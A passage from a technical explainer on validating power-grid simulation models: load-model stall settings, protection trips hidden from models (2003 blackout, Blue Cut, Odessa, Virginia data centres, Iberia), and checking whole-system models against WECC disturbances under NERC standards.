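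The defaults can change considerably in a few years. NERC's 2016 reference treated 60 percent of a server farm's load as electronic and 25 percent as Motor A. By 2020, EPRI listed NERC's default as 90 percent electronic and no Motor A. In the 2016 settings, 60 percent of Motor B tripped when the voltage fell to about half of normal. EPRI's sample settings for commercial fans had no undervoltage tripping. A planner using the older values could have simulated a large loss of fan load that would not occur with the newer ones.

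Engineers can help correct the estimates by playing recordings back through a load model, as they do with generators. But few recorders are close enough to customers. Nearby generators and other equipment also affect a recording from a 345 kV line, for example, and an automatic fitting program may adjust the load model to make up for errors in the models of that equipment.

The disturbance planners most want to record, a fault on all three phases during a hot afternoon peak, is also rare. Most faults involve one phase and are not known to cause widespread stalling. EPRI considers recordings of single-phase faults useful mainly for adjusting the model's protection settings to match how much load disconnected. It advises engineers to start with the survey-based load mix, hold constant the parameters they know from laboratory tests, and adjust only a few others. Stall and trip thresholds need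 manual adjustment, because small changes in them can make the simulated load jump. EPRI adds that even a carefully fitted model will not be definitive, because the load will have changed by the next event.

### How much depends on the stall settings

Suppose two simulations differ only in Motor D's stall setting, and in both a fault lowers the voltage at the air conditioners to 48 percent of normal for four cycles. With the default threshold of 45 percent, Motor D keeps running and the voltage recovers at once. With the curve NERC's task force recommended in 2019, Motor D stalls, because three cycles below 49 percent are enough to stall it. If air conditioners make up 30 percent of the load in the small circuit, the voltage after the fault is then 87 percent of normal instead of nearly 100.

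The switch is abrupt because one Motor D represents all the air conditioners at a substation. Real units stall at different voltages, and those at the far end of a feeder usually receive a lower voltage than those near the substation. The model can therefore underestimate stalling just above the threshold and overestimate it just below. Engineers have worked on versions in which only some of the motors stall at a time.

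A more detailed model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. EPRI compared two models with a real 4-ton air conditioner during a four-cycle dip to 50 percent voltage. The real unit slowed, then drew a surge of current as it sped up again. The standard Motor D model did not reproduce the surge. A newer model, with equations for the motor's speed and magnetic field, did. But it showed the motor drawing reactive power when the real unit was supplying it, because the model left out the unit's starting capacitor. It also could not restart a motor that had stopped completely. EPRI warned that the newer model could exaggerate the surge at a substation by making every air conditioner speed up at once.

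In the first phase of its composite load model, WECC prevented air conditioners from stalling by setting the time needed to stall to a very high value, such as 9,999 seconds, as Tenza and Ghiocel explained. WECC approved this version for planning and operating studies in 2013. A study using it represented a share of air conditioners at each substation but could not have produced a FIDVR event caused by them. Anyone reviewing such a study needs to check the stall settings as well as the name of the load model.

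The model can do much better with stalling switched on. According to DOE and NERC's *Workshop on Fault-Induced Delayed Voltage Recovery (FIDVR) & Dynamic Load Modeling* (2015), the industry's standard programs could "accurately reproduce the evolution of a FIDVR event" once engineers knew what had started it. *Fault Induced Delayed Voltage Recovery (FIDVR)*, a paper on modelling guidelines, describes a simulation that replicated a 2004 event at Edison's Valley substation. But engineers studying a past event can choose stall settings that fit the recording, while a planner studying next summer has to choose them without knowing the temperature, the mix of load or how deep the voltage dip will be. EPRI recommends running the study with a range of plausible settings, which at least shows whether its conclusion depends on one of them.

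### Who uses the model, and what the rules require

By 2020 all the most common simulation programs included the composite model, and EPRI reported that their versions gave essentially identical responses. This shows that the programs solve the equations consistently, but not that the equations describe a particular feeder. Many utilities were then still using an older "complex load model", which represents motors but cannot reproduce FIDVR, and a significant number were changing to the composite model. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has called existing load models inadequate for the growing numbers of air conditioners and small generators, and proposed a new class of models.

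In Houston, CenterPoint Energy's *CEHE Load Interconnection Data Request Form* (2024) requires customers who want to connect a load of 75 MW or more to submit a dynamic or EMT model of it. The utility begins its study only after it has received and validated the required data. The October 2025 version of the form also makes a detailed survey mandatory for loads of that size and links to manuals for the composite model. The composite model was therefore in practical use in 2025, though one utility's form doesn't show how many planners use it or whether they enable stalling. By 2026, researchers had also built an EMT version to study how stalled motors interact with inverter-based plants.

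In 2010, NERC recommended strengthening its modelling data standards, then numbered MOD-010 to MOD-015. Under their successor, MOD-032, planners and planning coordinators must jointly set requirements for data, including demand data, and the companies responsible for the data must supply it. A separate transmission planning standard, TPL-001, requires studies of peak conditions to include a load model. The model can be an aggregate one, but it must represent the expected dynamic behaviour of loads and account for induction motors.

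Neither standard requires anyone to test each load model against measurements, although MOD-026-2 will require generator owners to test their own models this way. MOD-033 covers comparisons of whole-system models with the real grid, which test load only together with everything else. A planner can therefore meet the rules with a composite model built from regional surveys and default stall settings, even if nobody has compared it with a recording from the feeders it represents. The generator rule would be hard to apply to ordinary load, because no customer is responsible for a feeder's combined behaviour and nobody can stage the test. But a utility can install monitors near customers, as Edison did at Valley, and wait to record a fault on a hot day.

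## Finding the protection settings that a model leaves out

Trip settings, like limiters, usually have no effect in small tests and mild disturbances. A relay that disconnects a plant at 110 percent of normal voltage does nothing at 109 percent, so even years of recordings below that level can't confirm that a model has the right setting, or that it includes the relay. Such settings have caused some of the largest surprises on the grid. Solar plants, and more recently data centres, have disconnected together after ordinary faults that circuit breakers cleared correctly.

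### Why a good fit cannot reveal a trip setting

Suppose that an engineer tests a 300 MW solar plant by moving its voltage 5 percent above and below normal. The plant has an overvoltage trip that acts at once at some unknown level, V_trip. The simulated output is

P_sim = P_normal while the voltage has stayed below V_trip

P_sim = 0 once the voltage has reached V_trip

The engineer measures the fit by adding up the squared differences between the recorded and simulated output:

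E = Σ (P_recorded − P_sim)²

The voltage never exceeds 1.05 per unit during the test. The simulated plant stays connected for any V_trip above 1.05, so E is the same for all those values. The table shows what happens if a later fault pushes the voltage to 1.12.

| Trip setting in the model | Error in the 5% test | Simulated output at 1.12 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.06 | E | 0 MW |
| 1.10 | E | 0 MW |
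| 1.15 | E | 300 MW |
| 1.20 | E | 300 MW |
| No trip in the model | E | 300 MW |

Repeating the test, even a thousand times, would not distinguish these models. Software that adjusts parameters to reduce the error would leave V_trip at its starting value, which is often a default, because changing it would not reduce the error.

Engineers learn a little more from a disturbance that the plant survives. If the plant stays connected at 1.08, any instantaneous trip must be set higher. But most trips have a delay. A plant set to trip after one second at 1.10 will survive a tenth of a second at 1.15, so surviving a brief peak rules out only settings with both a lower threshold and a shorter delay. When a plant does trip, engineers learn that some threshold was too low, but they still have to find out which of the plant's many protective functions acted.

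Engineers can safely cross a protection threshold on a test bench by feeding artificial voltages into a relay or an inverter's controls. But they can only test functions they know about, and several of the cases below involved functions nobody had thought to test.

### August 2003: heavy load that looked like a fault

Many transmission lines have distance relays, which divide the measured voltage by the current to get an impedance. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so a low impedance normally indicates a fault. Under its "zone 3" setting, a relay detects faults well past the end of its own line and trips after a delay, as a backup in case a relay further away fails.

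Heavy load at low voltage can produce the same reading. If the voltage sags to 85 percent of normal and the current rises to 150 percent of the line's rating, the measured impedance is 0.85 / 1.5, or 57 percent of its value at rated load. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that a relay tripped the Sammis-Star line in Ohio on this kind of reading at 16:05:57 on 14 August 2003, when the line was overloaded but had no fault. Its loss began the fast part of the cascade, in which similar relays opened more lines across Ohio and Michigan. The blackout cut off about 61,800 MW of demand.

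A power flow model that includes a line's thermal rating but not its relay would show only an overload, which operators often have some minutes to relieve. If the model included the relay, the same study would show the line disconnecting within seconds.

### Solar plants that stopped during cleared faults

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California caused fifteen faults on high-voltage lines. The most serious came at 11:45, when two phases of a 500 kV line short-circuited. Breakers cleared the fault in about 42 milliseconds, and no solar plant lost its connection to the grid as a direct result, but solar output still fell by 1,178 MW, according to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017).

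About 700 MW tripped because inverters calculated that the grid's frequency had fallen below 57 Hz, although it never fell below 59.867 Hz. An inverter uses a control called a phase-locked loop to track the angle of the voltage waveform, and it calculates frequency from how fast the angle changes. A fault can shift the angle suddenly. The resulting error in frequency is roughly

Δf = Δφ / (360° × Δt)

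A backward shift of 10.8 degrees over 10 milliseconds therefore looks like a drop of 3 Hz, from 60 to 57. (Real controls filter the signal, so the exact numbers vary.) These inverters were set to trip within 10 milliseconds at 57 Hz.

Another 450 MW or so stopped injecting current because the voltage fell below 90 percent of normal. Engineers call this momentary cessation, since the inverter stays connected and resumes once the voltage recovers. Direct-current overcurrent protection tripped a further 100 MW, and the manufacturers had not found the exact cause when NERC published its report.

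The rules had contributed to both main losses. PRC-024-2, the standard on generators' voltage and frequency protection, had come into force that June. Its table for the western grid listed "instantaneous trip" at 57 Hz and below, and manufacturers thought this meant that tripping was required. NERC's investigators recommended clarifying that a plant may trip at those frequencies if it needs to protect its equipment, but doesn't have to. Some manufacturers and owners also thought the standard allowed momentary cessation inside its "no-trip" area. Many inverters had default settings from IEEE 1547, a standard for small generators on distribution networks, because US electrical rules required a certification based on it.

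NERC described the behaviour as an "unknown potential risk", so planners had not been studying it. To estimate the danger, engineers replaced every solar model in the study area with a generic one that included momentary cessation. The simulation program still could not represent the frequency error, and the engineers assumed that the manufacturer's new settings, which added a five-second delay, would eliminate it.

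The results depended heavily on the assumed settings. One simulated fault interrupted 7,198 MW when inverters were set to pause output below 90 percent voltage, and 5,421 MW when the threshold was 75 percent. In a related study by Southern California Edison, a 50 percent threshold affected very few inverters. Frequency fell to about 59.84 Hz if all the plants below 90 percent voltage paused and recovered within a second. If they tripped instead, which NERC considered highly unlikely, it fell to about 59.37 Hz, low enough to start disconnecting customers. Plant owners had reported recovery times between 0.1 and 10 seconds, but in the real event the output took about two minutes to return.

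Edison and the Californian grid operator identified eleven such events by May 2017, with losses ranging from 30 to 1,178 MW. NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) covers one that followed another wildfire in October 2017, and NERC and WECC's *April and May 2018 Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbances Report* (2019) covers two more. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* describes four in 2024, three of which removed 1,046, 532 and 698 MW. The grid's own protection worked properly in all four.

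### Odessa, twice

Texas had its first widespread loss of solar output on 9 May 2021, after a fault near Odessa. NERC's *May June 2021 Odessa Disturbance* reports that the grid lost more than 1,100 MW of solar output, some of it from plants up to 200 miles away. The largest part of the loss came from a function that tripped an inverter when the voltage angle shifted by 10 degrees. ERCOT (2022) noted that this function was separate from the inverter's "ride through settings". An engineer could have checked all of those settings against the model, found that they matched, and still missed the one that tripped the plant.

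NERC had advised years earlier that inverters should not trip when the grid's phase angle changes, and the manufacturer decided that other protection made this trip function redundant. The manufacturer began shipping new inverters with the function disabled, but removed it from existing plants only when their owners asked.

A nearly identical event occurred at the same location on 4 June 2022. The grid lost both solar and conventional generation, and the combined loss nearly exceeded the largest loss the Texas grid is designed to withstand, according to NERC's *Odessa Disturbance Illustrates Need for Immediate Industry Action on Inverter-Based Resources* (2022). NERC wrote that many of the causes were systemic and that planning and connection studies should capture them. A study using only positive sequence models would have had difficulty capturing them, because those models leave out the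 fastest controls.

Some inverters had tripped because their controls drove the current above its rated limit during the fault. TRC's *Insights from the Odessa II Power System Disturbance* describes other corrections after the 2022 event, including raising overvoltage thresholds closer to what the equipment could withstand and lengthening the delays on frequency trips. A longer frequency delay had also been the main remedy after Blue Cut, six years earlier.

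### Data centres and the third voltage dip

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a failed lightning arrester caused a permanent fault on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia. Because most faults are temporary, automatic equipment reconnects a line shortly after it trips. The equipment tried three times at each end of this line, but the fault remained, and the grid's voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, and nearby voltage fell to 25 to 40 percent of normal.

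About 1,500 MW of data-centre load dropped off the grid without the utility disconnecting any of it. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* traces most of the loss to a control scheme inside the data centres. The scheme counts voltage dips and, typically after three within a minute, switches the site to backup power until staff switch it back. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW left the grid and stayed off for hours.

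A test with a single dip could not have revealed this scheme, however deep the dip. Many data centres use batteries to ride through a dip and return to the grid within moments. A model with only this behaviour would match a recording of one or two dips but be wrong by more than a gigawatt on the third. The electronic load in the composite load model has the same weakness, because it responds to voltage but does not count dips.

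Operators had not anticipated the loss, and planners had traditionally prepared for losing large generators rather than large loads. NERC later assessed 33,282 MW of operating data-centre load and found that grid models could not predict how 77 percent of it (25,504 MW) would behave in a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*.

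Virginia lost about another 1,500 MW of load in February 2025, and about 3,800 MW on 22 July 2026. PJM published preliminary findings on the 2026 event from the local utility, Dominion. A correctly cleared fault made 2,970 MW of data-centre load switch to backup power. The voltage then rose because less power was flowing through the lines, and the high voltage made another 1,099 MW disconnect. (The two preliminary figures add up to slightly more than the total.) A model with every undervoltage setting correct could therefore miss more than a quarter of the loss.

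### Overvoltage trips in Spain

The blackout that hit mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 also spread through protection settings. Each plant that disconnected on high voltage stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and tripped more plants. The first three major losses, of 355, 727 and 928 MW, occurred within 20 seconds. Investigators for ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, reported in a briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), that many protection settings either diverged from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs. Meyer-Tien points out in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that the voltage on Spain's 400 kV network could reach 435 kV in normal operation, but the rules let generators disconnect at 435 or 440 kV. In the briefing, the investigators did not attribute the blackout to the absence of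 protection settings from study models.

### Getting the settings into the model

The engineer starts by downloading the settings in use from the equipment. These should include the threshold, delay and measured quantity for every function that can reduce or stop the output, and the conditions for returning to service. Asking only for "ride-through settings" is too narrow, as Odessa showed. On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert on data centres and similar loads, calling on planners to collect the settings of backup power systems, models of the protective devices where each site meets the grid, and details of how the load reconnects. Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, describes these requests in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary in POWER Magazine.

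The engineer then compares each setting with the model and simulates conditions beyond each threshold to check that the model trips when the plant would. The comparison may also show that the plant's settings are stricter than necessary. Texas RE reported that, in NERC's analysis of inverter-based plants, 66 percent of owners had set protection that limited ride-through even though their equipment could withstand more. Copying such a setting into the model makes the study more accurate, but the owner can also make the grid safer by relaxing it at the plant.

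Limiters need to act before protection does. If a generator's limiter allows 120 percent of rated field current for 20 seconds before reducing it, but a relay trips the generator after 10 seconds at the same level, the relay will act first, even though either setting might be reasonable alone. The grid then loses the generator just when it most needs reactive power, as happened when the McNary generators tripped in 1996.

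Planners also have to simulate the trips, so that the program disconnects equipment when its voltage, frequency or current crosses a threshold. The planning standard TPL-001 requires them to simulate how protection is expected to act, but allows generic relay models and assumed ride-through limits. A planner who is unsure about a setting can run the study with several values, as engineers did after Blue Cut, or use a pessimistic default. According to Savalia, ERCOT's guidance for large loads is to assume that a site with doubtful settings disconnects if the voltage stays below 75 percent for 20 milliseconds, and does not reconnect during the simulation.

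That default would have tripped the Virginia data centres at the first voltage dip in July 2024, but most of the load left at the third. This error is on the cautious side for estimating how much load the grid might lose. Planners need a default for each kind of trip, though, because an undervoltage default would not have predicted the second wave in July 2026, which high voltage caused.

### Ride-through rules and records

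A ride-through rule requires equipment to stay connected within stated limits of voltage and frequency, which makes the planner's problem much easier. If every plant must stay connected up to a voltage of 1.10 per unit, a planner studying a disturbance that reaches 1.08 only needs evidence that each plant complies, and does not need to know whether a particular one trips at 1.15 or 1.20.

NERC's protection and control standards, which have the prefix PRC, cover much of this work for generators and lines.

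| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| PRC-019 | Generator owners coordinate voltage controls and limiters with protection and equipment limits, at least every five years |
| PRC-023 | Owners set line relays so that heavy load does not trip them; one option is to allow 150% of the line's rating at 85% voltage |
| PRC-024 | Owners set voltage and frequency protection so that it does not trip a generator within stated limits |
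| PRC-025 | Owners set generator relays so that they do not trip under heavy load during a disturbance |
| PRC-028 | Owners of inverter-based plants install disturbance recorders |
| PRC-029 | Inverter-based plants ride through stated disturbances |
| PRC-030 | Owners of inverter-based plants investigate and correct unexpected changes in output |

PRC-023 addresses the relay problem from 2003. PRC-029 addresses the weakness that Blue Cut exposed in PRC-024 by covering the whole plant's behavior, whichever function causes it. A hidden 10-degree trip could comply with a rule about voltage relays, but a plant that stopped because of it could still violate PRC-029. Owners of some older plants can claim an exemption if their hardware cannot meet the limits.

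Recording every unexpected trip shows whether the earlier steps worked. Much of the Blue Cut analysis relied on slow control-room data, which NERC warned could miss brief losses. After that event, the inverter manufacturers found the frequency error by playing high-speed recordings from nearby substations back into their inverters. An inverter's fault codes can also identify which function acted, if the owner saves them.

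Data centres are only now coming under mandatory rules of this kind. In July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to file standards for "computational loads", which include data centres and cryptocurrency mines, by the end of the year. The proposed standards passed their final industry ballot in October. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that they would apply to computational loads of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November.

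PJM said in August that NERC's initial standards would not set minimum ride-through requirements, and that it expected those in 2027. Planners may therefore get better data about data centres before national standards require data centres to stay connected during disturbances. In Texas, ride-through rules for large loads took effect earlier, on 1 August 2026. Some equipment will be hard to improve. In a summary of NERC's lessons from disconnections at cryptocurrency mines, PJM (2026) warned that enhancements were unlikely to prevent disconnections during faults on more than one phase.

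### What can still stay hidden

A firmware update can make a downloaded settings file out of date. To fix the overcurrent trips at Odessa, the manufacturer's staff must visit the plant and change its firmware and parameters. According to NERC's *2022 Odessa Disturbance Webinar*, the plant's EMT model must then change too, and only plants whose owners request the update receive it. Two plants with the same inverters may therefore respond differently to the same fault. A planner needs a list of the plants that have received the fix before assuming that a known defect is gone from the whole fleet.

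Undocumented logic is harder to deal with, because engineers cannot ask for a setting they don't know exists. Some inverters in service at the time of Blue Cut came from manufacturers that had gone out of business. For others, the laboratories that certified the design no longer existed, and the original designers might not be available to explain it. Bench tests with recorded faults may expose hidden functions in this equipment, but they cover only the waveforms that engineers choose. A function that counts dips or responds only to an unusual angle may not act in any of those tests.

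Many settings are also in equipment on customers' premises. During the Iberian blackout, one inverter company reported that generators smaller than 1 MW had tripped, including household solar systems. Planners can't inspect every installation. Grid operators can estimate the settings from the rules that applied when the equipment was installed, but installers don't always follow those rules. Large data centres are easier to identify, though Savalia points out that a single campus may have thousands of devices whose settings determine when they disconnect from the grid.

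Two settings can also each be correct but cause problems together. In July 2024 the line's reclosing equipment and the data centres' counters both worked as intended, so checking either against its documents would have found nothing wrong. A region with 1,000 settings has 499,500 possible pairs, too many to examine by hand, so engineers have to look for equipment that responds to the same event on a similar timescale. To do that, each owner needs to know what the others have installed. Savalia wants utilities to publish the reclosing sequences on lines that supply data centres, so that the people who set the counters can take them into account.

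## Checking a whole system model against a real disturbance

Engineers can check how equipment behaves together by simulating a past disturbance in the model of the whole grid and comparing the results with recordings from many places. This tests the power plant models, the network data and the load models at once. But it is slow, and when the simulation and recordings disagree, the error could be in any of thousands of models.

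### Why accurate parts can make an inaccurate whole

Playback gives a plant's model the recorded voltage and frequency. A whole-system simulation has to calculate them, so an error in one model can cause errors in all the others.

Some errors appear only when models run together. Many plants connect two or more generators to the same bus (a node in the network), and each generator has a regulator trying to hold the voltage there. If one regulator aims slightly higher than the other, the first keeps raising its reactive output while the second keeps lowering its own. WECC's *Model Validation and System Performance Analysis for PDCI RAS Event* (2014) describes the usual remedy, reactive current compensation, which lowers each regulator's target as its reactive output Q rises:

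V_target = V_set − xQ

If x is 0.05 per unit, a typical value, a 0.1 percent difference between two generators' setpoints makes their outputs differ by only 2 percent of their rating. If x is zero, the outputs can drift apart. If x has the wrong sign, every increase in output raises the target and causes a further increase. Two of the industry's main simulation programs, PSLF and PSS/E, use opposite signs for x, so copying data from one to the other without changing the sign can make a stable plant unstable in simulation.

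Data files can also conflict. Shetye, Jang and Overbye (2018), in *System Dynamic Model Validation using Real-Time Models and PMU Data*, describe a generator with a capacity of 240 MW but a listed rating of 4 MVA. The rating came from the grid operators' model, where it did no harm because that model had no dynamics. Once the researchers added dynamic data, the generator became wildly unstable. The program calculates a machine's stored energy by multiplying its inertia constant H by its rating. If H were 4 seconds, the listed rating would give 16 megajoules, while the researchers' rule for correcting such ratings gives 264 MVA and therefore 1,056 megajoules.

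The whole model also depends on facts that no component test covers, such as which lines and capacitors were in service and how much power customers were drawing.

### Choosing an event and matching the conditions before it

Engineers need a disturbance big enough to change the quantities they want to check. The loss of a large generator shifts frequency across an interconnection, while switching a line may affect only the area around it. NERC's *Technical Rationale Project 2021-01 System Model Validation with IBRs* (2025) advises planners to choose events in which the load and the share of inverter-based generation differ from those in events they have already studied.

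They then collect recordings from PMUs and fault recorders, logs of breaker operations, and control-room data, all of which must be timed against the same clock. NERC noted in its 2010 white paper that control rooms may sample at different intervals, such as three or five seconds, so two utilities can report quite different flows between their systems. Owners also delete recordings after a time, sometimes before anyone asks for them.

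Next, engineers adjust a planning case to represent the grid just before the event. They set the status of each line, the output of each generator, the positions of transformer taps, the capacitors in service and the load. Much of this information is in the control centre's energy management system, but the operators' model usually has a different structure. It shows every circuit breaker in a substation, whereas a planning case usually merges all the connected equipment at one voltage into a single bus. If an open breaker has split a substation in two, engineers have to identify the split and edit the planning case to match. The two models may also use different names for the same generator.

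A generator's reactive output and terminal voltage depend on each other, so an engineer can check the model by entering one and seeing whether the power flow solution reproduces the other. Large errors that faulty meters can't explain suggest that the network data are wrong.

### The 2003 reconstruction

Investigators of the 14 August 2003 blackout needed a power flow model of the eastern grid as it stood before the first failures. Building it took several months and thousands of hours, and NERC still called the validity of the result "questionable". NERC wrote in 2010 that the process had hardly improved since.

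The work did show that the models in use at the time understated how much reactive power customers drew. Planners often derive reactive load from an assumed power factor, the ratio of real power to total power in megavolt-amperes, and small errors in it matter. For example, a load of 1,000 MW draws about 203 Mvar of reactive power at a power factor of 0.98 and 329 Mvar at 0.95. A study that assumed 0.98 when the true value was 0.95 would omit 126 Mvar that generators and capacitors would have to supply, and its simulated voltages would be too high.

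Afterwards, both the official inquiry and NERC recommended that regional councils compare their models with actual system performance. NERC wanted the councils to set up procedures within a year.

### Running the simulation and tracing the errors

Before simulating the event, engineers run the whole model for 5 or 10 seconds with no disturbance, much as ERCOT does with models of single plants. If the frequency or voltage moves, some of the data conflict and later results cannot be trusted.

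Shetye and colleagues' model failed this test at first. They were simulating a disturbance from the spring of 2014 on an unnamed grid with tens of thousands of buses. They started from a snapshot of the operators' model taken eight minutes before the event and added dynamic data from a planning case. They could match this data to generators supplying 92 percent of the output. Some hydroelectric units were pumping water or running without generating, so their real power output was negative, but their governor models were meant for generation. After the researchers disabled those governors and corrected implausible ratings, the simulated curves were flat.

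The engineer then lists the sequence of events, with the time of each fault, trip and switching operation, and simulates it. An unmodified planning case for the right year missed the lowest recorded frequency by almost 0.1 Hz. Adding its dynamic data to the operators' snapshot brought the simulated and recorded curves much closer together, and using data from a spring case instead of a summer one brought them closer still.

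Voltages were harder to match. The researchers ranked the buses by mismatch and examined the worst one, where the PMU recording showed two sudden drops that the simulation lacked. Records showed that a nearby capacitor had tripped 3.3 seconds into the simulated period and that operators or automatic controls had inserted a reactor, which absorbs reactive power, at 6.3 seconds. Adding both events to the simulation greatly improved the match. Adjusting nearby exciter models might also have improved it, but would have introduced errors into good models.

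A mismatch between recorded and simulated flow on a major path can have more than one explanation. Suppose a large generator trips in the south and the recorded flow from north to south rises more than the simulated flow. NERC suggests that northern governors may have responded more strongly than their models. Southern governors may also have responded less strongly than theirs, as the western tests of May 2001 found. Engineers need recordings from individual plants to tell which explanation is right.

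When engineers find the faulty data, they should ask the owner to correct it, because an error fixed only in a private copy will return in the next base case. NERC allows an interim model fitted to the recording until the owner supplies a final one.

### May 2013: the frequency recovered too far

On 30 May 2013, fires in southern California caused repeated faults on the Pacific DC Intertie. When that line suddenly stops carrying power south, the Northwest has a surplus that would surge onto the alternating-current lines. To prevent this, a remedial action scheme (RAS), which automatically carries out planned emergency actions, disconnected generators at Grand Coulee, Chief Joseph, McNary and The Dalles, for a net loss of 2,895 MW. Frequency fell from 59.973 to 59.69 Hz, then settled at 59.804 Hz.

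WECC's engineers simulated three and a half minutes of the event. They began with a planning case for a lightly loaded summer day and took most generator outputs from an operating model of the whole West. Setting this up was much faster than in earlier studies, but they found several errors:

- Many transformers at northwestern wind plants had the wrong tap setting, which made the plants draw far too much reactive power.
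- Several phase shifters, which steer power between lines, appeared as ordinary transformers.
- Generators at Little Goose dam went unstable because their reactive current compensation was zero.
- Generators at Magcorp kept oscillating because theirs had the wrong sign, very likely after a conversion from PSS/E.

The corrected model matched the initial fall in frequency and the initial change in power on the major paths reasonably well. It also reproduced the strongest oscillation, as the table shows.

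| Oscillation | Recorded frequency | Recorded damping | Simulated frequency | Simulated damping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North-South B (strongest) | 0.39 Hz | 12.15% | 0.414 Hz | 12.75% |
| North-South A | 0.24 Hz | 10.4% | 0.222 Hz | 29% |
| Colstrip | 0.698 Hz | 11.66% | 0.57 Hz | 37.8% |
| Unnamed | 0.891 Hz | 13.65% | 0.79 Hz | 8.65% |

WECC attributed the poor agreement in the last three rows to the small size of those oscillations, which made them hard to measure. That is plausible, but North-South A has about the same frequency as the swings that broke up the grid in August 1996, and the simulation gave it nearly three times the recorded damping. This event therefore doesn't show that the model simulated the most dangerous western oscillation correctly.

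The simulation matched the later part of the event less well. Its frequency recovered further than the real one, and its major paths picked up too little power. Both errors suggested that the model again had too many governors responding. The engineers set more steam units to run at fixed output, including one at the Jim Bridger coal plant, and put some gas turbines under load control. These changes barely affected the settling frequency. The engineers had not found the main cause, and they recommended collecting data on how individual generators had behaved in several large events.

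They also found that errors from a study of an outage on 4 July 2012 were still in the database. One was the compensation setting of a generator at Klamath Falls, which was 0.15 in the model but zero in the plant's test report, even though WECC already had the right value on file.

### May 2014: a good frequency match, with flows still off

At 23:18 on 16 May 2014, a 500 kV line between John Day and Grizzly in Oregon tripped while the line beside it was out of service for construction. The California-Oregon Intertie was carrying about 3,400 MW. The northwestern RAS disconnected 2,563 MW of hydroelectric and wind generation and switched on the Chief Joseph braking resistor for about half a second to absorb energy from generators that were speeding up. The resulting power swing set off another RAS at Kemano in British Columbia, which tripped a 110 MW unit. About 40 seconds after the line tripped,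 a boiler problem shut down a 445 MW unit at Springerville, Arizona. Frequency fell to 59.72 Hz, and no customer lost power.

WECC's *Model Validation Report for May 16, 2014 RAS Event* (2014) describes a simulation that included all these trips and the switching of capacitors and reactors. The simulated frequency matched the recordings "quite well", according to the engineers, but the simulation was less accurate for flows on major paths and the responses of individual generators.

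A model can match the recorded frequency and still get the flows wrong, because frequency depends mainly on how much generators respond in total, while flows depend on where those generators are. Suppose the north loses 2,000 MW and governors replace all of it. If the model has 1,200 MW of the response in the north and 800 MW in the south, and the real figures are reversed, the frequency may look right while the flow between the regions is wrong by 400 MW. Transfer limits apply to flows, so a frequency match alone should not reassure a planner much.

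The study also shows how much repair a model may need before it will run. Several hundred megawatts of wind generation in California's Tehachapi area had no dynamic models, so the engineers subtracted its output from the load. They also replaced unstable wind models in the Northwest with the previous year's data. Little Goose and Magcorp still had the compensation errors found in 2013.

The generators at John Day and The Dalles share reactive power through a control called cross-current compensation, which PSLF could not represent. This causes no trouble when identical units have the same output, as they often do in planning cases. But on 16 May the units at John Day had different outputs, and the simulated units became unstable. The engineers got the simulation to run by replacing each unit's recorded output with the average.

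Shetye and colleagues probably studied the same event. In WECC's sequence, a capacitor tripped 2.3 seconds after the line opened and a reactor followed at 5.3 seconds. Those times agree with the ones Shetye and colleagues found if their simulation began with one undisturbed second, as they recommend. The two studies therefore should not count as matches with two separate disturbances.

WECC's engineers then used the model to simulate the disturbance with different control actions. The grid would probably have stayed stable without either the Kemano trip or the braking resistor, and the resistor had made the swing at Kemano larger. The engineers had no dynamic model of the Kemano scheme, so they entered its trip by hand. A planner using the same database could not have discovered that one scheme would set off the other. The engineers also concluded that Springerville would very likely trip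 if two Palo Verde nuclear units failed together, because the frequency would fall further than it had in May. They asked Kemano's owners for a model and for PMUs at the plant, and planned to supply default models for the missing wind plants until the owners provided better ones.

The better frequency match doesn't show that anyone had fixed the governor problem from 2013. WECC had not systematically reviewed how plants respond to frequency since 2003, and the report recommended using control-room data for such a review.

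### What MOD-032 and MOD-033 require

Under MOD-032, generator owners, transmission owners, distribution providers and others supply the steady-state, dynamic and short-circuit data that planners specify for a system model. Singh's *NERC Project 2021-01 System Model Validation with IBRs* shows how these data go into one base case for the interconnection, and how each planning coordinator then checks the part for its own area under MOD-033.

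FERC approved the latest versions of both standards in February 2026. The new MOD-032 covers inverter-based plants more fully, including small ones connected to distribution networks. It allows both custom models and models from the simulation programs' standard libraries. In 2010, NERC complained that owners gave utilities accurate models when connecting a plant, but confidentiality agreements often kept those models out of the shared case.

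Under NERC's *Steady-State and Dynamic System Model Validation* (2025), the August 2025 draft of MOD-033-3, each planning coordinator must have a documented process with four parts:

1. At least every 24 months, it compares its power flow model with the actual system, using a state estimator case or other real-time data.
2. It compares its dynamic model with recordings of a disturbance that affected its area, using an event within 24 months of the last one it studied.
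3. It sets guidelines for deciding which differences are unacceptable.
4. It sets guidelines for resolving them.

If no suitable disturbance occurs within 24 months, the coordinator uses the next one. It has 24 months after each disturbance it uses to finish the dynamic comparison. A coordinator that uses disturbances from months 1 and 23 may therefore finish the second comparison in month 47, and planners could keep using a faulty model for two years after a disturbance it fails to reproduce. Operators must provide recordings within 30 days of a written request, or state that they have none.

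The coordinator sets its own standard of accuracy. FERC's original order, in 2007, was firmer, directing that planners simulate real events and modify any model whose output was "not within the accuracy required". NERC's board adopted the first version of MOD-033 seven years later.

### Who checks a whole interconnection

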